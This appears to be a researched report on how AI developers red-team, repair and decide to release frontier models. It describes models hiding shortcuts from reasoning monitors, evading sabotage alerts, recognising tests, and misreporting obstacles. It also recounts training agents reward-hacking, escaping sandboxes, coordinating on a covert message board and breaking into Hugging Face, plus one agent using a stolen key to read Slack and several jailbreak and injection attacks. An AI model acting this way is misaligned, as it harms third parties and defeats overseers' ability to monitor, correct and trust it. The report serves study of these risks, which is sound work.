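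CAISI first thought that OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless. It then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. The attack required expertise in conventional security and AI agents, and the team had experts in both. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

Early access helped CAISI understand the product's design, but CAISI red-teamed the system after release, so the flaws reached the public. This is a good reason to use outside testers and to give them enough time to finish before a launch.

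UK AISI spent longer on OpenAI's biological safeguards, from May 2025 until at least the release of GPT-5 in August. It received helpful-only models, prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI's internal policies and the written reasoning of the models that monitored users. OpenAI also turned off its system for banning accounts. The two teams met roughly once a week, and UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports.

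Without this help, a real attacker would have had much more trouble finding some of the weaknesses. By the end, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a jailbreak that worked on many requests and got past all the safeguards. Its attempts also set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried the same thing. The safeguards became harder to beat through repeated rounds of attacks and repairs, so a few days of testing could not have shown the change.

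### Who controls the outside test

In all of these cases, the developer chose the testers and decided what they could see, and it may also control what they publish. A testing company that hopes to work on the next launch has a reason to avoid conflict with the developer, even if nobody asks it to change a result. OpenAI has worked with its private red-teaming companies on several launches, which makes them better at attacking its systems but also gives them more to lose if OpenAI stops working with them.

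AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes that testers should control their own reports and that their pay should not depend on what they find. AI companies should not own the testers or have other significant business with them. The letter also proposes that companies use several testing organisations and let them disagree publicly. These conditions would help, but a developer could meet them and still choose testers whose methods were unlikely to reveal much.

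Developers have some good reasons to control testers' access. A tester with a helpful-only model could misuse it, and one who works for several companies might accidentally reveal one company's secrets to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping the model on the developer's servers, using temporary accounts and recording what testers do. But setting this up takes staff time, which may be scarce just before a launch.

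Security is a poor reason for very short tests, however. If a company trusts a tester with a model for three days, it can probably trust them for 20. Longer tests mainly take more staff time and may delay the release. Developers could reduce the delay by starting outside tests earlier and repeating the most important ones on the final version.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version could not have caught problems such as the Hugging Face incident, which happened during development. Some risks also depend on a company's own procedures, for example on whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo therefore wants testers to work inside the company, with the same access as employees.

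Anthropic began a version of this in October 2026. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that six METR staff members had started work there and that the company could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, so the evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

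METR's first assessment under this kind of access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research rather than whether a particular model was safe to release. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but readers still have to take much on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was to avoid helping other AI developers.

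METR had the right to say that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. This protection is valuable because readers can at least see where the public evidence is incomplete, whereas a report edited without disclosure could look complete.

OpenAI has moved more slowly. In September 2026 it promised to let outsiders assess models during training, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, noted that the company had named no partners and set no terms of access. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement fell short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

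Even employee-like access doesn't make a tester independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't, partly because some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR itself disclosed these ties and the research centre it shares with some of those people. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR.

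*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported doubts about both the science and the independence of evaluations. Better rules on pay and publication would not solve the problem Apollo had with Astra, which often suspected it was being tested. Neither better science nor deeper access would answer Gyges's last objection, that testers who find something alarming can tell the company and perhaps the public but have no authority to stop the release.

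## Repairing what the tests find and testing again

By this stage the developer has findings from automated attacks, its own staff and outside testers. For each one, it has to confirm that the fault is real, judge how serious it is, choose a repair and check that the repair worked. It also saves the test case so it can check later versions for the same fault.

### Confirming a fault and judging its severity

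The developer first repeats the request or task with the same model version and settings to measure how often the fault occurs. Without this measurement, it can't tell later whether a repair has made any difference.

Sometimes the test is at fault. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health test because it had configured the test wrongly. In another test, a monitor had to decide whether Astra had done something that required the user's approval. OpenAI's staff read the cases the monitor had missed. Most were disagreements between the monitor and the grader that retraining Astra would not have fixed, and these showed no sign that Astra had hidden anything.

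OpenAI grades misaligned behaviour in coding work from 0 to 4. Most cases are mild, such as claiming more success than the work supports. Level 3 covers actions a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a wider misaligned plan.

To estimate how often Astra would misbehave, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks and had Astra take the next turn, while another model simulated the tools. The monitor raised 34 flags at level 3 or above for Astra, about one for every 1,600 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat program. Neither model reached level 4. Although Astra had fewer flags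 overall, the monitor flagged it more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

### Choosing the repair

More training changes the model itself, so the repair applies in every product that uses it. But training is slow and can disturb behaviour that was already good.

Changing the model's standing instructions is much quicker. OpenAI tested its models on realistic office tasks that could all be completed safely, with and without the policy that tells the model when to ask for approval. The policy cut Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's rate was 3.4% without the policy and 3.0% with it. Astra did better without the policy than Sol did with it, which is a good argument for training. The policy still reduced Astra's unauthorised transactions, from 6.8% to 4.3%.

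A safeguard classifier can stop an attack that the model failed to refuse, and developers can adjust it quickly. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that look for signs of cyberattacks in the model's internal activity. It also improved their coverage of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. The main drawback is that classifiers block some legitimate work.

Account limits put more of this burden on people who have given the company some reason for suspicion. OpenAI's monitoring also uses more context for high-risk accounts, which should help against someone who spreads an attack over several harmless-looking requests. Account limits are much less useful against an attacker who opens a new account.

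Monitoring can catch faults that nobody found before release. Whenever Astra uses tools, OpenAI's monitors check its reasoning and actions and can stop anything that looks unauthorised. The user may then be able to review the action in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding product, but a task run through the API stops. OpenAI warned that the monitoring would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

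A monitor can also miss things. OpenAI told Astra to sabotage a replica of the company's systems and hide what it was doing. A very sensitive monitor that saw both Astra's reasoning and its actions caught almost every attempt, but it would raise too many false alarms for everyday use. Astra sometimes kept its sabotage below the priority level at which the ordinary monitoring system alerts the security team.

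Developers therefore combine several safeguards. If a model and a classifier would each stop 90% of attacks on their own, and they fail independently, 1% of attacks get past both. But a disguise that gets past the model may also get past the classifier, and then the share of attacks that succeed could be close to 10%. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also concluded that security controls must be robust and independent of one another.

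### Training on attacks

A developer can repair a model by training it on attacks and rewarding it for resisting them. OpenAI did this for Astra on a large scale. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Resistance to indirect prompt injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480.

OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, both in this training and in the prompt injection test, so the test may make the improvement look larger than it is. The success rate of Gray Swan's human-written attacks within 15 attempts fell by about two-thirds, while failures on OpenAI's own test fell by about 94%. The two tests measure success differently, but a model could well become better at resisting the attacker it trained against than at resisting others.

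An attacking model tends to have habits, such as a favourite cover story or way of phrasing things. A model trained on its attacks could learn to recognise those habits but not the dangerous request underneath, and would then fail against someone who wrote differently. OpenAI therefore had a held-out attacker, which had contributed nothing to the training data, write half the prompts in each of its fixed sets of jailbreaks.

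It helps to score the familiar and unfamiliar halves of the test separately. A total of 90% could come from 90% on each half or from 99% on familiar attacks and 81% on unfamiliar ones, and the second result is much more worrying. A held-out attacker from the same company may still use some of the same methods as the training attacker. OpenAI also held out attackers that adapt over several turns, which it says were quite different from those used in training. Astra improved against them too, which is better evidence that the repair generalises.

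### Testing again

A retest needs enough attempts to detect the original fault. If a fault appears in 2% of runs, an unrepaired model would still pass 20 runs in a row about two times in three. It takes about 150 runs to bring the chance of an unrepaired model passing all of them below 5%. The developer should also try reworded versions of the attack, since the model may have learned to refuse only the original wording.

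The retest also has to cover other subjects and harmless requests. Astra's scores generally improved on tests that combine text and images, but its score on hateful content fell slightly. OpenAI considered the drop unimportant because it was not statistically significant. That is reasonable for one small change among many tests, but only a larger test could rule out a real decline.

The developer then keeps the case as a regression test and runs it on every later version to see whether the old fault has come back. OpenAI tested Astra this way against jailbreaks from its previous testing periods. OpenAI has retired two older prompt injection tests from its system cards because recent models had saturated them, but a saturated test can still be worth running as a regression test, since a sudden failure would suggest that an old fault had returned.

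### The Hugging Face incident

In summer 2026, OpenAI repaired a fault in its test environment and restarted its tests. Within days, the models it was testing had broken into another company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report describe how this happened.

OpenAI trained and tested its models on isolated virtual computers. Many of these computers had no internet access but could install software through an internal service. On 8 May, an agent in training received a task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online files the agent couldn't reach. The agent attacked the software service to get to the internet and failed, but left a file there. Four days later, another agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message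 board for agents that OpenAI had intended to work separately.

By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the service. An internal team noticed some of this around that time. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents using the message board during a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about, removed the exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. OpenAI resumed hacking tests on 7 July. A day later, agents had found another way to leave messages and a different flaw that let them reach the internet. The repair had closed particular routes, but the models still tended to look for new ones.

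Agents stuck on their tasks now looked for answers on other companies' systems. On 10 July, one found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials already exposed online and shared them on the message board. Over the next three days, agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, ran code on dozens of servers and copied four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, with some involvement from Sol and none from Astra.

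Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and announced its involvement on 21 July.

#### Why the models did it

The agents were trying to get a high score by cheating, which is known as reward hacking. OpenAI found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and test code during one training run that contributed to the research model. The training had then reinforced this behaviour.

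The test also gave the agents no good way to stop. It came from ExploitGym, the set of hacking exercises, whose 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already obtained the required answer by cheating, but they kept going because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

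OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test. It says later tests indicate that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. This is somewhat reassuring about customers' use of the models, but not about capability tests, which have to run without some of those safeguards.

#### What outsiders could examine

OpenAI also asked for an outside investigation, which was done by two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that they spent six days at OpenAI and found that roughly 700 agents had communicated and coordinated.

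However, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That excluded the missed warnings of May and June, which OpenAI's own report covers. But the blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found OpenAI's report short on self-reflection about decision making and safety culture. The public still knows much less about why nobody stopped the tests in June than about what the agents did. OpenAI says it is still reviewing its procedures.

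#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It held back a major run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. It also locked away the research model's weights and began requiring new models to pass alignment tests before its staff could use them as coding agents.

OpenAI also built new tests from the incident. One was the ExploitGym test with planted targets, which Sol attacked in about 55% of the hardest cases and Astra in none. OpenAI had not trained Astra on planted targets but had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, so the result is some evidence that this training generalised. Astra solved only 1.3% of the assigned problems. In nearly all the other cases it did as OpenAI wanted and failed without attacking the planted targets.

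Another test used an imitation of the message board filled with instructions to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed them.

OpenAI cautioned that a result of zero in the planted-target test "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary". The test had only two kinds of planted target, both in unusually difficult hacking exercises. UK AISI's results support this caution, since Astra attacked unrelated software in 12% of the institute's simulated exercises. Astra often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

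### How a repair can hide a fault

A developer can improve a test score without repairing the fault, most obviously by training on the test questions. If a company trains ten versions of a model and releases whichever does best on a test, it has also partly fitted the model to that test, even if no version was trained on it. OpenAI built some of its alignment tests only after Astra had finished training, so their first results largely avoid this problem. Once those results influence the next model, the company needs new tests.

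#### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is in a test. In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. Apollo Research found higher rates in scenarios designed to provoke deception and sabotage, where Astra mentioned a possible test in 41.1% of samples and GPT-5.5 in 27.7% at the same reasoning setting. In UK AISI's tests, some of Astra's suspicions came from real flaws in the simulation, and UK AISI could not yet tell how much the suspicions affected Astra's actions.

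Recognising a test is harmless if the model would have behaved the same way anyway. OpenAI therefore looks separately for "oversight gaming", in which a model acts on its beliefs about who is grading or watching it, making the result less meaningful. OpenAI likens tests that a model recognises to tests whose questions have leaked into the training data.

One check is to remove the cases in which either model mentioned that it might be in a test. When OpenAI did this with the replayed coding tasks, Astra's advantage over Sol in serious flags was 57%, compared with 53% for all the tasks, so the advantage did not come from tests that Astra said it had recognised. But this check can't detect suspicions that a model doesn't write down.

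Astra can control much of what it writes in its reasoning, as UK AISI also found. With reasoning of medium length, it followed OpenAI's instructions about its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about something else. Astra described sunlight crossing a wooden desk in its written reasoning and still answered correctly.

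More realistic tests should be harder to recognise. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes coding tasks set in real internal code for alignment research. The tasks give a misaligned model opportunities to tamper with safeguards, which a model simply doing its job would have no reason to do. The researchers don't add artificial weaknesses to the code, which removes one clue that the model is being tested.

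#### Google's accidental penalty

A repair can also damage the evidence that a developer uses to find faults. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google's October 2026 account of the safety work on its new model, describes an example. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty by leaving a shortcut out of its reasoning, even if it still took the shortcut.

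Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the increase in unmentioned shortcuts.

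If actual cheating rose by the same 26% as the signs of cheating, every 100 shortcuts at the beginning would have become 126 by the end, and the number that went unmentioned would have grown from 11 to about 46. A developer who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the model was cheating less.

Developers can reduce this risk by not basing rewards on a model's written reasoning, so that the model gains nothing from hiding its intentions there, but this may not be enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra's reasoning, yet Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still trying to find out why.

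## Deciding whether the model may be released

Testing and repair never remove every fault, so someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They can release the model, release it only to certain people or for certain uses, delay it, or withhold it. The company that built the model usually makes this decision, but in June 2026 the US government began to take part.

### Who decides at OpenAI

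OpenAI's staff write two reports for the Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether a model has reached a capability threshold. One of them, the Capabilities Report, contains the results of tests for dangerous abilities and anything that affects how to interpret them. If the group finds the results inconclusive, it can ask for a closer study, such as a laboratory trial or an evaluation by outside experts.

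If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. In the report, staff describe how the planned release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each of these risks, how well those safeguards work, and how much risk remains. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or different release conditions.

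The group may take into account a safeguard called "trust-based access", which means giving the model only to people who are unlikely to misuse it. A model could therefore be acceptable for 20 chosen customers but not for the public. In that case the company has to decide again before releasing the model to everyone, because doing so removes the safeguard.

The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees these decisions. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that this committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved.

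Employees can report a possible breach of the framework, and can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. This lets them object to a release but not stop it. OpenAI also tells the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This instruction is sensible when two safeguards would work equally well, but it could discourage the group from recommending a long delay when the evidence is unclear.

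The leaders' decision depends on the quality of the reports they receive. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Who decides at Anthropic and Google

Under the second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. The third version, in force by April 2026, relies on regular Risk Reports covering all the company's models. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those in the last report, it must publish an explanation of how the new model changes the report's analysis.

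These documents give their ratings in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, rates the risk from misaligned models as very low, but higher than for previous models. Anthropic withheld that model from general release even though its policy did not require it to. The choice was cautious, but someone who had read only the policy would have predicted the decision incorrectly.

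Google publishes less about who makes the final decision. Google DeepMind has an internal Responsibility and Safety Council that reviews its models, and its assurance evaluations provide evidence for release reviews. This information doesn't show whose objection would be enough to stop a launch.

### Deciding before the model leaves the company

A model can do damage without being released, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face during tests. Companies have therefore started to decide separately whether their own staff may use a model.

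For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before giving staff wide access to an early version of a model, Mythos Preview. It wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's systems. OpenAI made an alignment evaluation a condition of using GPT-6 Astra internally.

OpenAI has since proposed going further. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The aviation and nuclear industries already use them. OpenAI describes this standard as a goal, because each new level of AI capability can bring unplanned behaviour.

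### How the written frameworks compare

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

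These are some of the results for the three companies:

| What the researchers scored | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Median of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 21% | 28% | 21% | 17% |
| Defining how much risk is acceptable | Under 10% | 16% | Under 10% | Under 10% |
| Reducing risk | 41% | 38% | 27% | 21% |
| Commitment to stop if safeguards fall short | 50% | 50% | 25% or less | 25% or less |
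| A dedicated executive for risk | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The scores cover only what each company has published, so a company would score badly if its careful process was unpublished, and would get credit for an excellent document even if it ignored it. The researchers also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The low scores are still a problem for people outside the company, who have little besides the document to judge it by.

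#### How much risk is acceptable

None of the 12 companies defined acceptable risk by combining how bad a harm would be with how likely it is. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, for instance, gives numbers for casualties and economic damage, but not the probability the company would accept.

Suppose a release could cause a disaster that kills 5,000 people. The expected number of deaths is five if the chance is one in 1,000, and 0.05 if it is one in 100,000. Many people would reject the first risk and accept the second, perhaps in return for large medical benefits. OpenAI's definition covers both, so a reader can't tell which of them the company would accept.

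Google DeepMind is even less specific about misalignment. It called its capability levels for that risk exploratory and attached no criteria for acceptable risk to them.

#### How good the safeguards must be

A clear framework would set a required standard of protection for each level of danger. For example, it might require that jailbreaks succeed less than 1% of the time once a model reaches a certain level of hacking ability. Stelling and colleagues found hardly any numerical requirements for safeguards against misuse, and no company scored above 10% on this point.

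Under OpenAI's framework, staff choose how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach. The framework doesn't set those levels itself, so an outsider can't use it to judge whether Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on cyber jailbreaks was good enough, or whether 85% would have been.

#### When the company must stop

OpenAI promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified protections, but this promise did not cover withdrawing a model that people were already using. Anthropic mentioned withdrawal as a last resort. It committed to pausing the training of more capable models but used weaker language about release.

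Astra was the first real test of OpenAI's promise. In 2025, the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. But it was still rewriting the framework when Astra approached that level in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), and it paused only part of its work on the model. Whether this kept the promise depends on when OpenAI had "specified" the protections, which is hard for outsiders to judge.

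Many of the other commitments are also open to interpretation. Most companies do not make clear who can veto a release, and they often write that they "may consider" a step or will take it "as appropriate". A promise to consider something is hard to break, but Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that such flexibility may be practical, because nobody knows yet which safeguards will work on future models.

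#### What happens if a competitor is less careful

OpenAI once had a simpler rule that it would not release a model posing more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the company dropped this rule in April 2025 and might now release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts, announce the change publicly, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's framework had a similar clause, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

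OpenAI's conditions should stop two companies with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting each other, since each would have to remain more careful than the other. A single careless developer could still lower the standard for everyone else. The clause has some justification, because a safeguard achieves little if anyone can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. However, it ties the standard to competitors' behavior, so the standard could fall while the danger stays the same.

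### OpenAI delays one Astra and shelves another

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, several weeks late. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had paused everything after the Hugging Face incident and then "took extra time" to make sure the launch was safe. In August, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public, so a delay could have cost them money.

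On 28 September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back with them.

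*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI had made the model more persistent and needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. A persistent agent that tries another route when the first one fails will finish more tasks, but it is also more likely to look for a way around a deliberate barrier.

The decision to scrap Astra 6.1 probably hurt OpenAI. It came the day before the company's annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, expected some people to dismiss the announcement as a publicity stunt, but pointed out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

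"The bar" itself is much less clear. OpenAI's 2025 framework has detailed capability thresholds, but its standard for a model's behaviour is only that signs of deception and scheming should be "sufficiently minimal". Jain and her colleagues seem to have relied on their own cautious judgement. A different group could have released the model under the same wording.

OpenAI had rejected only one version of the model and planned to keep working with the same base model. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but that in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work.

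This suggests that the standard for release may be roughly how the last released model behaved. That standard is easy to apply and should stop models from getting worse. But it would let a new model keep the earlier one's faults, and GPT-6 Astra had sometimes attacked unrelated software in the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

### METR agrees with Anthropic's rating, for a different reason

Anthropic judged that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low. METR reviewed this claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right.

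A developer can argue that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause harm, because safeguards would stop it, or because it is unlikely to try. METR relied mainly on the first argument, since it thought the models' limited capabilities were doing more to keep the risk low than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

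This matters because a rating that depends on what a model can't do may be out of date within months, as Anthropic trains each new model to be more capable than the last. Good safeguards and alignment training could carry over to later models, but the company would have to test them again.

METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. It had seen examples, left out of the public version, that made the company's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did. Outside review worked well here in that the reviewer saw more than the public and could publish its disagreement. But METR reviewed the rating after Anthropic had made it, and could not have blocked a release.

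### Google publishes its safety report after the release

In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as a "preview". Three weeks later it published a six-page model card with some information about safety testing. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that experts saw the delay as an apparent breach of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits.

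Google called the accusation "inaccurate" and said a fuller technical report would follow when it made the final version generally available. It planned one report per model family. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, described the six pages as part of "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". He also worried that versions fine-tuned for purposes such as cybersecurity might get no report of their own, even though fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour considerably.

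Google had reportedly completed its internal evaluations before releasing the model, even though it published its report late. The delay meant that nobody outside the company could check the release decision while it still mattered. Labeling the model a "preview" did little to limit who could use it, and Google was even offering it widely to American college students.

That same week, OpenAI said it would not publish a report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", as OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many tests. Yet OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which had received a safety evaluation. A company that promises reports on its frontier models, or on its final versions, can still decide which models count as frontier or final.

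### What the law requires before release

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Companies can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office their framework for managing these risks and, before putting a new model on the market, a report on its risks and safeguards. The company decides whether the risks are acceptable and doesn't need the office's approval to release the model.

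California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers their internal use of models. They must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model, so a three-week delay like Google's would now be harder to defend. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

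A company that can be fined for breaking its own promises has a reason to make vague ones. The fine is small compared with what a leading model can earn, so damage to the company's reputation may matter more.

Companies have started to write separate documents for these laws. In May 2026, OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to cover California's law and the EU Code, and kept its Preparedness Framework for its own decisions. The two can define catastrophic risk differently, according to the new framework. For example, the new framework covers harmful manipulation, though OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. In this case, the law seems to have widened the list of risks the company must formally address.

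### The US government steps in

In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for the federal government to examine the most advanced models for national security risks. The government would have up to 30 days before a model's public release, about as long as the EU Code's 20 business days for most evaluations. The order described companies' participation as voluntary, and officials had not fully developed the framework by the end of the month.

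The government had already used much stronger measures. In mid-June, a few days after Anthropic unveiled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the administration barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, probably because it could not quickly check every user's nationality. Officials had been worried since earlier that year, when Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws that criminals could exploit.

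On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, only customers the government had approved could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. There were about 20, whom OpenAI did not name. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that OpenAI did not think Sol crossed the company's own risk threshold. But OpenAI accepted that there might be unforeseen risks, especially if people combined Sol with other tools, and gave this as a reason for a phased release. It expected to make the model more widely available "in the coming weeks".

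OpenAI's participation was formally voluntary. But the government had just forced OpenAI's main competitor to withdraw two models, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing would harm the company.

Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said the government had allowed Mythos 5 to return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had written to the company that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress". Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version of Mythos, stayed offline. Officials seem to have been concerned mainly with who would use the models, rather than which was more dangerous. Mythos 5 went to a few known organisations, while Fable 5 was meant for the general public.

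### Whether officials should choose the first customers

The best argument for government involvement is that a company has a financial interest in releasing its own model. Jackson welcomed OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra but thought it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was OpenAI's to make. A more careful company loses customers to its rivals, and companies that are behind have even more reason to take risks. Jackson wants a legal framework in which governments assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

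Governments may also know things that companies don't, because intelligence agencies have information about which criminal groups and foreign states are planning attacks and which power grids or hospitals are most exposed. Governments could use this information to give a model first to the people who most need to repair their systems.

The main objection is that officials made these choices without rules. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was deciding company by company who could have the newest model: "No law. No process. No oversight." A company that officials left out would not know what standard it had failed to meet or how to appeal.

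Such a system is also open to favouritism. Anthropic was suing the government at the time, after the Pentagon had designated it a national security risk and Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. The restrictions on its models may have had good security reasons, but without published criteria, Anthropic and its customers could not tell whether the dispute had played a part.

Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University and former security chief at Facebook, disputed the evidence. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. He said "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" thought the action had a factual basis. If he was right, the restriction kept a useful tool from defenders while attackers could use similar ones.

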